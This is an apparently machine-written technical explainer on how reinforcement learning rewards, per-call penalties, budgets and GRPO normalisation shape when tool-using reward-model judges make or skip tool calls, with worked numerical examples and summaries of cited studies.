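# Crediting useful tool calls and penalizing wasteful ones when training reward models

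## What a tool-using reward model is and how its calls are rewarded

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares another model's answers. Developers use these scores to train large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, by making high-scoring answers more likely. After training, they can also generate several answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score. Humans can judge answers too, but their judgments are slow and expensive to collect.

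Most reward models work only from the text of the question and the answers. A tool-using reward model can also run a program, search the web or inspect a document before it judges the answers. Each of these tool calls takes time and computing power. Some calls decide the judgment, many don't change it, and a few make it worse. How often a reward model makes calls, and on which questions, depends heavily on what developers reward during training.

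### From scores to written judgments

The simplest reward model takes in a question and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers train it on preference data: pairs of answers to the same question, with a label that marks the better one. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, write the usual training loss as

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

Here x is the question, y₊ the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one and r the score. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. Training reduces the loss, which pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down.

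A judge is a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which may be a score for one answer, a choice between two, or a ranking of several. Unlike a reward model that only outputs a number, a judge can use tools, because it can write a program or a search query as part of its reasoning.

A judge without tools can use only the text it is given and what it learned in training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations in which this is not enough. The judgment may depend on a fact outside the text, such as whether a piece of code runs, or on knowledge the judge lacks, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. Researchers have given judges tools that match these gaps. Code execution and search were the most common among the 34 tool-using judges that You and colleagues classified by hand.

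### One rollout, step by step

A rollout is one complete run of the model, from the prompt to the verdict, including any tool calls. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from its judge, TIR-Judge. The user had asked for a letter to a friend who had moved away, written entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. The judge had to compare two candidate letters.

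The judge first wrote down that it needed to check the capitals and the number of Os, then wrote a few lines of Python to do so. Text generation stopped, an interpreter ran the code, and the results went into the judge's context. They showed that letter A had 58 Os and was all in capitals, while letter B had 60 Os but some lower-case text. The judge then resumed writing and chose A. Without the interpreter, the model from which Xu and colleagues had trained this judge miscounted the Os as 23 and 20, concluded that both letters failed, and chose B.

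One call was enough here, but a rollout can include several. After each result, the judge can make another call, correct a faulty program, or stop and give its verdict.

In some systems, a fixed procedure decides which tools to call, if any. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model with set questions about each answer, such as whether running code might help. If no tool looked useful, their system used an ordinary judge instead. The alternative is to train the judge to make these decisions itself.

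Researchers first trained reward models to use tools by imitation. In 2023 Li and colleagues built Themis, a reward model with seven tools, including a calculator, a code interpreter and Google search. They used GPT-4 to write example traces containing a thought about whether to use a tool, the call itself, and a rationale that drew on the result. Themis learned to reproduce such traces and then output a score, which makes it a hybrid of scorer and judge. To teach it when a call was unnecessary, Li and colleagues mixed examples with and without tools. The total number of calls rose early in training and then fell, while incorrect calls gradually declined. On their own test set Themis ranked 93.3 percent of pairs correctly, against 75.6 percent for a plain scorer built on the same base model. It seems to have generalized poorly: when You and colleagues ran it on three general benchmarks, it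 scored between 50 and 52 percent overall, roughly what guessing would give. In 2025 researchers used reinforcement learning to train the decision to call a tool. Xu and colleagues did this with TIR-Judge, which they believed to be the first of its kind, and Hu, Shi and colleagues did it with a search-using judge in *OpenReward*.

### How reinforcement learning trains a judge

Reinforcement learning can train the judge using only preference labels, without the demonstrations of good tool use that imitation requires. The judge produces several rollouts for the same pair of answers, and a program compares each verdict with the label. In the simplest version, a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then makes the text of successful rollouts more likely and the text of unsuccessful ones less likely.

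(The word "reward" does double duty here. A finished judge supplies rewards for training some other model. While the judge is itself in training, it receives rewards for its verdicts. It is the second kind of reward that shapes its calls.)

A common algorithm for this is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a solver, meaning a model that answers questions itself instead of judging answers. For a group of n rollouts on the same prompt, with rewards r₁ to rₙ, GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

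Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ) ) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. The advantage measures how much better a rollout did than its siblings. Suppose a judge produces four rollouts on one pair, and three of them reach the correct verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one has about −1.73. If all four verdicts are correct, every reward equals the mean, and the group contains no information about which rollout was better.

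In the standard form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Tool output is usually an exception. Xu and colleagues, for instance, left the interpreter's output out of the loss because the judge did not write it. All the tokens the judge wrote in a rollout, including those in each tool call, still receive the same advantage.

Suppose one of the three correct rollouts contains two tool calls. The first counts the letters, and the count decides the verdict. The second searches the web for advice on writing to friends, but the reasoning never uses the results. Both calls receive +0.58, so training makes both more likely. If the same two calls had occurred in the rollout with the wrong verdict, both would have received −1.73, and training would have penalized the letter count for an error made elsewhere.

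Separating the two calls requires comparing many rollouts. Rollouts with the letter count should end in correct verdicts more often than rollouts without it, whereas the web search should make no difference. This signal is noisy, more so for judges than for most solvers. A judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, so one correct verdict is weak evidence that any call in the rollout helped. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant of GRPO that rewards individual reasoning steps, but this variant needs a second model to score them.

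### The value of a call

Whether a tool call deserves credit depends on how much it changes the judge's chance of reaching the correct verdict. If that chance is p₀ when the judge continues without the call and p₁ when it makes the call, the value of the call is p₁ − p₀.

A needless call is one whose value is zero or negative. A skipped check is a call that the judge didn't make even though its value was positive. Both definitions depend on probabilities before the outcome is known, so a single rollout can't show whether either error occurred. For example, a judge that guesses a letter count correctly without calling a tool has still skipped a check.

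The value of a tool call depends on the judge and on when it makes the call, so code execution and search have no fixed value. Findeis and colleagues tested judges on pairs of long factual answers, one of which contained planted errors. With a bare prompt asking for the better answer, GPT-4o agreed with the correct label 63 percent of the time, and their fact-checking system raised this to 81 percent. With a more elaborate prompt that had GPT-4o write its own answer first, agreement was already 78 percent, and the system added only 2 points. Better prompting had raised p₀, which left less for the tool to improve. A call's value can also fall within a rollout, since counting the letters again adds almost nothing once the judge has counted them correctly.

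Estimating the value of a call requires running the model on the same questions with and without the tool. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of solvers, did something close to this. It measured each model's accuracy on 6,431 questions with image-zoom and code tools available, then subtracted the model's accuracy without them. The difference is the value of having tools available, which differs slightly from the value of a call because it includes questions that the model answered without calling a tool even when it could. *PRIOR* also had another language model rate whether each call was justified. The paper acknowledges that such ratings cannot find skipped checks, since a skipped check leaves no call to rate.

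Three cases make the definitions easier to work with. The numbers are invented for illustration and come from no experiment.

| Case | Pair of answers | p₀ (no call) | p₁ (call) | Value of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The instruction sets a letter count | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| B | Two consoling messages | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | A pair on which the tool tends to mislead | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

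In case A, the judge should call the tool, and not calling it skips a needed check. In case B, a call is needless but only uses extra time and computing, without harming the verdict. In case C, a call is needless and makes the verdict worse. If the three cases are equally common, a judge that never calls is right about 72 percent of the time, and one that always calls is right 80 percent of the time. A judge that calls only in case A is right about 83 percent of the time and makes a third as many calls as the one that always calls.

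Each case has rough counterparts in real judges, although the published figures are averages over categories of questions, not values for single pairs. Besides the letter to a friend, case A resembles the competition-level programming problems of Findeis and colleagues, on which one strong prompted judge went from 38 to 72 percent agreement once it could execute code. It began below 50 percent because the judges without tools tended to favour the incorrect solutions, which GPT-4 had written. Case B resembles the chat and safety questions in the same experiments, where adding the tool system lowered agreement by at most about 2 percent. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues trained judges on identical data with and without code execution, the text-only versions did slightly better on chat and safety.

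Case C is less familiar but does occur. The system of Findeis and colleagues lowered agreement with the label by up to 9 percent on simple coding tasks, where the better judges without tools already agreed with it more than 97 percent of the time. They suspect noise from the execution pipeline. Themis, when Li and colleagues trained it on all tools together, also did worse than the plain scorer on the Google search pairs, ranking 64.9 percent correctly compared with 72.4 percent. That comparison is looser because the two models were trained separately.

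This mixture may help explain why tools have not consistently improved judges. You et al. compared published judges that carry out explicit checks, some with tools and some through several cooperating models, with judges that only reason in text, and found no uniform advantage for the first group. They also caution that the benchmarks, which consist of fixed pairs of answers, capture only part of what seeking evidence can do.

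A preference label records which answer is better and contains nothing about whether a call was worth making. Developers therefore have to decide what else, if anything, the reward should depend on. The main options are these:

- Reward the verdict alone, and ignore the calls.
- Charge for calls, by subtracting a per-call cost from the reward, or limit them with a call budget. Xu and colleagues set a limit of three per rollout.
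- Pay a bonus for tool use. Hu and colleagues used a gated bonus, which a rollout earns only if its verdict is correct.
- Adjust the reward to whether the question needs a tool. *AutoTIR* (2025), which concerns a solver, rewards search on knowledge-heavy questions and code on problems with heavy calculation.
- Credit each call for what it contributed, so that two calls in the same rollout can receive different amounts.

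## Rewarding only the correct verdict

The simplest objective rewards a correct verdict and ignores how many tool calls the judge made. With this outcome-only reward, the main advantage is that developers don't need to know in advance when a tool is worth using. Adding a bonus or penalty for calls requires guessing this, and the judge tends to learn to exploit any wrong guesses. Under an outcome-only reward, a call raises the judge's expected reward only if it makes a correct verdict more likely. The preference labels may contain errors, but the other objectives rely on the same labels.

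### Origins in solvers

The practice of rewarding only the final result comes from training models to solve tasks. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer factual questions with a search engine over Wikipedia. They rewarded a model only when its final answer exactly matched the reference answer. They left out a formatting reward because their model already followed the format. They also avoided a learned reward model, partly because language models are sensitive to the specific form of the reward. Their prompt allowed the model to search any number of times, or to answer directly if it needed no more information.

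Searches became more frequent during training anyway. Jin and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter model answered 43.1 percent of questions correctly, averaged over seven test sets, compared with 27.6 percent for a model they trained on the same data without search.

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, saw similar growth with a Python interpreter and competition mathematics. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Within 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40 to 80 percent. More of the code ran without errors, and more of it came before the final answer rather than after it as a check. Deducting 0.5 for code that failed to run did not improve accuracy, and they suspect that the penalty encouraged overly simple programs.

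Tool use can therefore grow without its own reward. It is harder to tell from these experiments whether it becomes excessive. Search and code often help with multi-step factual questions and competition problems, so a good objective should produce more calls on those tasks. *ToRL* also allowed only one call per response by default, so needless calls could not accumulate.

### How the reward acts on different calls

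Consider again the three invented pairs of answers, on which the value of a call is +0.35 (case A), 0 (case B) and −0.10 (case C). If the judge calls the tool in half of a large group of rollouts, GRPO produces these average advantages:

| Pair of answers | Rollouts with a call | Rollouts without a call | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: letter count | +0.42 | −0.42 | More calls |
| B: consoling messages | 0 | 0 | No consistent effect |
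| C: misleading tool | −0.12 | +0.12 | Fewer calls |

*PRIOR*, the study of solvers with zoom and code tools, derives the same pattern for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. For a single question, let q be the share of rollouts that contain at least one call. The call rate then changes over training time t as

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the accuracies of rollouts with and without a call. Their difference is in effect the value of the call, and its sign sets the direction. The factor q(1 − q) sets the speed: at a call rate of 5 percent, the change is about five times slower than at 50 percent. The derivation assumes that training can adjust the probability of every possible rollout freely, so it is not an exact description of GRPO.

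Even in case A, the judge can still skip checks after training, because every correct rollout earns the same reward, including those in which it guessed the letter count. In the idealized model, wrong rollouts disappear both with and without the call, p₀ rises to equal p₁, and training stops favoring the call. If accuracy is initially 0.95 with a call and 0.60 without, a call rate that starts at 50 percent ends at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61 percent. A real judge also has to handle new pairs, where earlier lucky guesses don't help, so its call rate should climb higher. However, repeated training on the same pairs could let it memorize verdicts and stop checking.

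Case B is different because nothing keeps the call rate stable. The average advantage is zero, but individual groups still differ by chance. Take a group of four rollouts, two with a call and two without, each with a 0.75 chance of a correct verdict. In about 27 percent of such groups, the rollouts with a call get more verdicts right, so training encourages calls. In another 27 percent, the opposite happens. These effects cancel on average, but the call rate can still drift over a finite training run. The judge also uses the same weights for every pair, so a habit it learns on letter counts may spread to consoling messages.

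Some evidence suggests that the effects of random rewards on a model don't always cancel out. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, researchers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. One explanation involves clipping, which limits how far an update can usefully change a token's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that this limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so likely tokens can gain more in absolute terms than unlikely ones. With a limit of 20 percent, a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but one of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. On this account, random rewards strengthened the model's existing tendency to reason in code.

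*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this and attributes the gains to test questions that the model had already seen. The debate is still open and concerns code as a style of reasoning, not calls to an interpreter. If clipping affects tool calls in the same way, a judge that already calls tools often would tend to call them more on pairs like case B.

### When calls multiply

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for the final answer, and the models' tool calls kept increasing during training. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which could call a Python interpreter in up to 16 turns. After supervised fine-tuning to imitate worked examples, the models were trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the DAPO-Math-17k set of mathematics problems. On 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American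 mathematics competition, the number of turns in which the 7-billion-parameter model called the interpreter rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Calls rose especially quickly in the 3-billion-parameter model.

To decide how many calls were too many, Zeng and colleagues defined a limit called tool@1024. For each problem, they took the largest number of calls that a model needed to reach a correct answer, then averaged these numbers over all problems. They measured the limit after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, and the models trained with reinforcement learning consistently exceeded it.

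This comparison probably overstates the waste. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and those may need more calls than the old ceiling allows. The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 40.0 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, up from 10.4 percent before either stage of training.

In a more convincing follow-up experiment, Zeng and colleagues continued training with a small penalty for each tool call in a correct response. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per problem while its accuracy stayed at about 92 percent, so it could evidently learn to do without most of them. On AIME 2024, calls fell from 4.5 to 2.3 per problem and accuracy fell from 40.0 to 35.8 percent. Some of the calls it dropped may have been useful, but 30 problems are too few to establish this.

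The largest model behaved better under the outcome-only reward. It averaged 0.5 calls on grade-school problems, down from 1.0 for the original model, and 3.2 on AIME 2024, up from 1.4. Fewer calls on easy problems and more on hard ones is roughly what developers would want. Supervised fine-tuning may account for part of the change, because the comparison covers both stages of training.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the growth in calls to the lack of a penalty for making them. Without a penalty, a gain of even 0.0001 in the chance of a correct answer justifies a call. This explains calls with a tiny positive value, which waste computing but aren't strictly needless, but not calls with no value at all, which seem more likely to come from chance or a habit carried over from harder problems.

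### When calls fade

In *PRIOR*, outcome-only training removed almost all tool use. The study used supervised fine-tuning to train three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each on a different set of 2,000 worked examples. A quarter of the examples in each set contained no tool calls. The rest contained one call each in the Low set, two or three in Medium, and at least four in High. All three models then went through the same outcome-only GRPO, with 32 updates of 512 questions each and five rollouts per question.

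| Examples used for fine-tuning | Reasoning before each call (tokens) | Effect of tool access on accuracy, before GRPO | Questions with a call, before GRPO | Questions with a call, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 623 | −0.3 points | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| Medium | 302 | −14.7 points | 58.5% | 20.8% |
| High | 161 | −20.1 points | 50.6% | 5.4% |

All three models finished with 66 to 68 percent accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have shown how differently they called tools. The pattern fits the equation. For the High model, tool use as a whole resembled case C, and training eliminated it. For the Low model, tools made almost no difference on average, as in case B, and the call rate rose modestly.

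The High model's calls may have been so harmful because its training examples had less reasoning before each call. The three sets had similar total lengths, so more calls left less room for reasoning before each one. *PRIOR* proposes that the model learns from this reasoning what it needs to find out and which call will provide it. The calls that the High model still made after training are consistent with this, since the average reasoning before a first call had grown from 266 tokens to 385.

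*PRIOR* tested the idea by choosing the High examples with the most reasoning per call. This left 320 of the 2,000 examples, and the model trained on them four times to keep the amount of training text similar. After the same GRPO, accuracy was 69.8 percent, compared with 66.2 percent for the full High set. A random selection of the same size reached 66.7 percent, and one that also matched the chosen examples' source, tool type, number of calls and length reached 68.4 percent. The mix of examples therefore explains part of the gain, and pre-call reasoning may explain the rest.

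A more direct test used the same examples but cut about half of the text before each call. With a larger selection of 720 examples, this lowered accuracy from 67.9 to 65.9 percent, even though the model saw the shortened examples twice as often.

Training on better examples did not reliably keep models calling tools. In a longer run of 64 updates, the model trained on the 320 chosen examples initially called tools on 58.5 percent of questions. This fell to 2.9 percent after 16 updates and rose to 19.1 percent by the end. The model trained on the full High set started at 59.8 percent and ended at 0.12 percent.

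To find out what had improved, *PRIOR* used another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, to rate samples of calls from both models. For the first call in each rollout, GPT-6.1-Sol was given the question and the reasoning so far, and rated whether a tool was warranted. For every call, it rated whether the tool and its inputs suited the next step. For both ratings, *PRIOR* withheld the call's result, the correct answer and which model had made the call. When code had run successfully, GPT-6.1-Sol also rated whether the model had interpreted and used the result correctly.

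After GRPO, the models differed most in how well they used results. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the model trained on the chosen examples used code results correctly 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.9 percent for the High model. It also chose suitable tools and inputs more often. GPT-6.1-Sol rated the High model's decision to make a first call as justified more often than the other model's on MathVista, but less often on a second test. Most of the percentages for first calls are multiples of 1/32, which suggests small samples. The model seems to have learned to make better calls from pre-call reasoning, but there is little sign that it learned when to make them.

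Other visual solvers have shown milder versions of this. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained for accuracy alone stayed near one tool call per sample. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that outcome-only training reduced the harm from tool calls more reliably than it increased their benefits. Hu and colleagues described "lazy searching" in the judge they trained to use a search engine.

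### What decides the direction

The value of calls at the start of reinforcement learning has the best support, because *PRIOR* derived its effect and observed a matching pattern. But the experiment did not isolate this effect, because the three sets of examples differed in several ways.

The starting call rate alone can't determine whether calls become more or less frequent, since the two models in the longer run started within two percentage points of each other and ended far apart. A very low rate could still persist indefinitely, because GRPO can compare calling with not calling only if a group contains both. With five rollouts per question and calls spread evenly across questions at a rate of 5.4 percent, about three quarters of groups would contain no call. At 0.12 percent, more than 99 percent would contain none.

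Early failures could put a judge in that position. A program that crashes lowers p₁, so a useful tool can look like case C until the judge learns to use it. Li, Zou and Liu returned error messages to their model so it could correct its code, and the share of working code rose.

Training can also break down. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose reward dropped suddenly after it began to jumble the special markers around its tool calls. Supervised fine-tuning on tool use beforehand stabilized training, which is good evidence that familiarity with the call format matters, at least for small models. None of these experiments varied only the rate of early failures, so its effect on the final call rate remains a conjecture.

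Familiarity with a tool can also matter in other ways. The models in *ToRL* already wrote code in 40 percent of their responses when training began, so there were plenty of calls to compare by reward. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) started from a solver that had already learned tool use from examples, and reinforcement learning raised its calls from below one per rollout to about one while accuracy improved. But familiarity doesn't guarantee that a model will keep using a tool, since the High model in *PRIOR* had seen more calls than the others and stopped making them fastest.

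The share of training questions that need a tool may be the most important of these factors for judges, and it is the least tested. *PRIOR* used the same questions for all its models, so it could not measure this effect. A simple calculation suggests how it might work. Suppose a judge can't yet tell case A from case C and calls the tool equally often on both. Each case A pair pushes the call rate up in proportion to 0.35, and each case C pair pushes it down in proportion to 0.10. If fewer than about 22 percent of these pairs belong to case A, the call rate falls overall, and the judge learns to skip checks it needs. Pairs like case B would not change this threshold, but they would make the training signal noisier.

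A judge could fall below such a threshold if trained mostly on ordinary chat, but stay well above it if trained on programming and precise instructions. The TIR-Judge results can't show whether this happens, because Xu and colleagues did not use an outcome-only reward. To earn full credit, their judge also had to follow the required format, write code that ran without errors and stay within its call budget.

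## Charging for calls and capping their number

An outcome-only reward doesn't discourage calls that leave the chance of a correct verdict unchanged, even though they take time and computing and fill up the judge's context. These calls add up because judges are run many times. When Xu and colleagues used TIR-Judge to pick the best of 16 answers, they ran a knockout tournament of 15 pairwise comparisons. One needless call per comparison would add 15 program runs to a single question.

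Developers can discourage such calls by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each one, or by limiting their number. Both are easy to implement because a program only has to count the calls in a rollout. Choosing the size of the penalty is harder, because one that is too large makes the judge skip necessary checks. With GRPO, even a tiny penalty can do this.

### When a call is worth its cost

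The simplest version subtracts a per-call cost c for each of the n calls in a rollout:

R = Rc − c·n

Here Rc is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A judge that makes no call can expect a reward of p₀, and a judge that makes one call can expect p₁ − c. The call therefore pays only if

p₁ − p₀ > c

In the three invented cases, the value of a call was +0.35 for the letter count (case A), 0 for the consoling messages (case B) and −0.10 for the misleading tool (case C). With a penalty of 0.05 per call, a call is worthwhile only in case A. Case B is no longer a tie, because a call there now loses 0.05. With a penalty of 0.40, a call isn't worthwhile even in case A. The judge gets more reward by guessing, and its accuracy on such pairs falls from 95 to 60 percent.

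With a penalty of 0.05 per call, one extra correct verdict offsets the penalty for 20 calls. A call that raises the chance of a correct verdict by only 0.03 therefore lowers the expected reward, and the judge learns to skip it. This still counts as a skipped check under the definition used here, but the developer has chosen to accept it.

The comparison also works for sequences of calls. Opening a document may not help until the judge searches it. If the two calls together raise the probability of a correct verdict by 0.35 and carry a total penalty of 0.10, a rollout that makes both receives a higher average reward than one that makes neither.

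Errors in the preference labels make a given penalty per call more severe because they shrink the measured gain from the call. Suppose 20 percent of the labels are wrong at random. A judge that is right 95 percent of the time then agrees with the label 77 percent of the time, and one that is right 60 percent of the time agrees 56 percent of the time. The letter count therefore raises the average reward by only 0.21 instead of 0.35. A penalty of 0.25 would leave the call worthwhile with clean labels but suppresses it with these.

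A high charge can also rank wrong verdicts above correct ones. At 0.40 per call, a correct verdict after three calls earns −0.20, while a wrong verdict without calls earns 0. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, avoid this by requiring that the charge multiplied by the largest allowed number of calls be less than 1. They trained a solver that answers questions about images and can crop them to see details. They charged only for calls that failed a test of usefulness and gave a bonus for those that passed. With a charge of 0.05 and a limit of six calls, every correct answer earned at least 0.7 more than any wrong one. The condition doesn't prevent skipped checks, however. A charge of 0.40 with a limit of one call satisfies it, and the judge would still guess at the letter count.

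Penalizing calls also makes it riskier to train repeatedly on the same pairs. A correct verdict with no calls now gets the highest reward on any pair, even if it was a lucky guess. In the idealized model of the previous section, rollouts like this eventually replace all others, however small the penalty, whereas without a penalty the judge kept making calls in about 61 percent of rollouts on the letter count.

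*Learning When to Use Tools*, a toy study that Srinivasan did alone for a Stanford course, starts from the premise that a model tends to overuse tools without a penalty and avoids helpful ones when the penalty is heavy. Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence. They tried a small penalty on a solver, which removed needless calls on easy problems but may have removed useful ones on hard problems. Some developers therefore make the penalty depend on the question.

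The number of calls is also only a rough measure of the resources a solver uses. On V\*, a test of finding small details in images, Peng and colleagues timed several solvers on the same type of processor. DeepEyes took 16.1 seconds per question with an average of 0.91 calls, while Mini-o3 took 7.3 seconds with 2.50 calls. These solvers differ in other ways, but the comparison shows that fewer calls don't always mean faster answers. A developer who cares mainly about time could penalize seconds or generated text instead of calls.

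### Forms of cost and budget

Subtracting a fixed amount per call is one of several options. The table compares five, using invented settings and the first two cases. Each cell gives the expected reward with one call, then with none.

| Form | Reward | Case A: call / no call | Case B: call / no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cost | Rc − 0.05·n | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.75 |
| Scaled reward | Rc × 0.9ⁿ | 0.86 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.75 |
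| Hard cap of three calls | Rc if n ≤ 3, otherwise 0 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Penalty above a budget of two | Rc − 0.1·max(0, n − 2)/2 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Target of one call | Rc − 0.05·\|n − 1\| | 0.95 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.70 |

All five schemes favor the call in case A. In case B, the linear cost and the scaled reward discourage the needless call, the cap and the budget do not break the tie, and the target encourages the call.

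A scaled reward multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the number of tool calls grows. Wang and colleagues (2025) used this type of reward to train solvers in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, which calls the method OTC-PO. A wrong answer gets zero reward with or without calls, so the penalty affects only correct rollouts.

This changes the rule for when a call pays. If f(n) is the factor after n calls, the first call pays only if

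p₁ / p₀ > f(0) / f(1)

When each call multiplies the reward by a discount, the value of a call depends on the ratio between the chances of being right with and without the tool, instead of their difference. This favors calls on questions that the model usually gets wrong without a tool. A solver that is right 5 percent of the time without a tool and 50 percent with one has a ratio of 10, so the call is worthwhile even under a severe discount. A judge choosing between two answers is normally right at least half the time by guessing, so its ratio can hardly exceed 2. If the first call halves the reward, the judge has almost no reason to make it, even when the call would settle the verdict. A discount that works for a solver may therefore be far too strong for a judge.

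In experiments with Qwen models on several question-answering benchmarks, Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3 percent fewer tool calls at comparable accuracy. They also report that tool productivity, roughly the number of correct answers per call, rose by up to 215.4 percent. The second figure adds little to the first, because making 68.3 percent fewer calls at the same accuracy raises the number of correct answers per call by about 215 percent.

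*AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports less favorable results for OTC. It compares OTC with ToRL, the outcome-only approach of Li, Zou and Liu, on a solver with 1.5 billion parameters. OTC consistently lost accuracy, including a drop of 14.2 percent in exact-match answers. The comparison allowed only one call per response, because multiple calls often made training unstable. It therefore tests whether OTC preserves a useful first call, but can't show how well OTC trims a long series of calls. Researchers may also tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. Still, one would expect this loss if the discount was too strong for a small model that relied on its tool.

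A hard cap on the number of calls is the crudest method. It limits the resources a rollout can use and stops runaway rollouts, but it does not penalize needless calls within the limit. A judge with a cap of three can make three needless calls on every pair of consoling messages without losing any reward. The cap also blocks the fourth call on a pair that needs it, such as two programs that a judge can distinguish only by running many tests.

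A cap may also lower the accuracy of a model that hasn't learned to work within it. Xu and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general-purpose model, a code interpreter and prompted it to act as a judge. On pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges, its accuracy fell from 93.4 percent without the tool to 90.1 percent with it. They attribute such declines to a limit on the number of turns, under which the model sometimes made too many calls and failed to finish properly. The tool helped on only one of the six tests, raising average accuracy from 74.8 to 78.0 percent on a mix of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following questions.

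**Charging above a budget.** A softer version allows some calls for free and charges for the rest. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which concerns solvers that need several tools in sequence, adds this term to the reward:

−α · max(0, n − B) / B

Here B is the budget and α sets the strength of the penalty. With a budget of two and α at 0.1, the third and fourth calls each add 0.05 to the penalty. The training examples come with a reference list of calls, and the budget depends on the length of that list plus some slack. The budget counts individual calls instead of steps, so a model that correctly makes three calls in parallel doesn't appear to exceed it.

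The penalty partly offsets an incentive to make extra calls. Another term in the reward credits the solver for covering the calls on the reference list, and making more calls increases the chance of a match. For examples that need no tool, *Synthesize and Reward* uses a simpler rule that gives 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise. Preference labels don't include a reference list, so the developers of a judge would have to obtain the budget in some other way, and needless calls would go unpenalized if the budget were too high.

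A budget can also set a target, penalizing rollouts that make fewer calls as well as those that make more. The training of Qwen3-VL, a model that reasons about images, used such a target. This can correct a tendency to stop checking too early, but it depends heavily on choosing the right target. For example, a target of one call on the consoling messages rewards the judge for making a call whose result it doesn't need.

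### How GRPO magnifies a small cost

In the methods described so far, the size of the penalty for a call determines which calls are worth making. GRPO can remove this effect because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group.

Suppose four rollouts on the same pair all reach the correct verdict and make 0, 1, 1 and 2 calls. With a penalty of 0.01 per call, their rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. Subtracting the mean of 0.99 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.007 gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With a penalty of 0.50, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but the advantages are exactly the same. Because all the verdicts are correct, only the penalty makes the rewards differ, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. Peng and colleagues prove this for any group in which every answer is correct and every call carries the same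 penalty.

When a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts, the penalty for a call keeps roughly its intended effect. Suppose two rollouts reach the correct verdict with one call each, a third reaches it with no call, and a fourth makes no call and is wrong. With a penalty of 0.01 per call, the correct rollout without a call has an advantage of 0.59 and those with a call have 0.57, so the call lowers the advantage by about 0.02. In the all-correct group above, the first call lowered it by 1.41, about 60 times as much.

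All-correct groups become more common as the judge improves. With eight rollouts per pair, a judge that is right 75 percent of the time produces an all-correct group on about 10 percent of pairs, while one that is right 95 percent of the time does so on about 66 percent. A penalty on calls that seems harmless early in training can therefore strongly discourage them later.

This pressure can remove calls whose benefit far exceeds their penalty. If a call raises the chance of a correct verdict on a pair from 0.80 to 0.95, and the penalty per call is 0.01, the gain is 15 times the penalty. The table shows the average advantage that GRPO gives the rollouts *without* the call, in groups of eight. These values are calculations, not experimental results.

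| Rollouts in the group that make the call | No cost | Cost of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | −0.37 | +1.11 |
| 4 of 8 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| 1 of 8 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

Without a penalty for calls, training correctly discourages skipping the call. With a penalty of 0.01, it encourages skipping the call in all three situations. The first row shows why most clearly. In more than half of such groups, all eight verdicts are correct, including the one reached without a call. The rollout without a call then receives an advantage of about +2.65 only because it made the fewest calls. It receives a comparable negative advantage if its verdict is wrong, but this happens only a fifth of the time.

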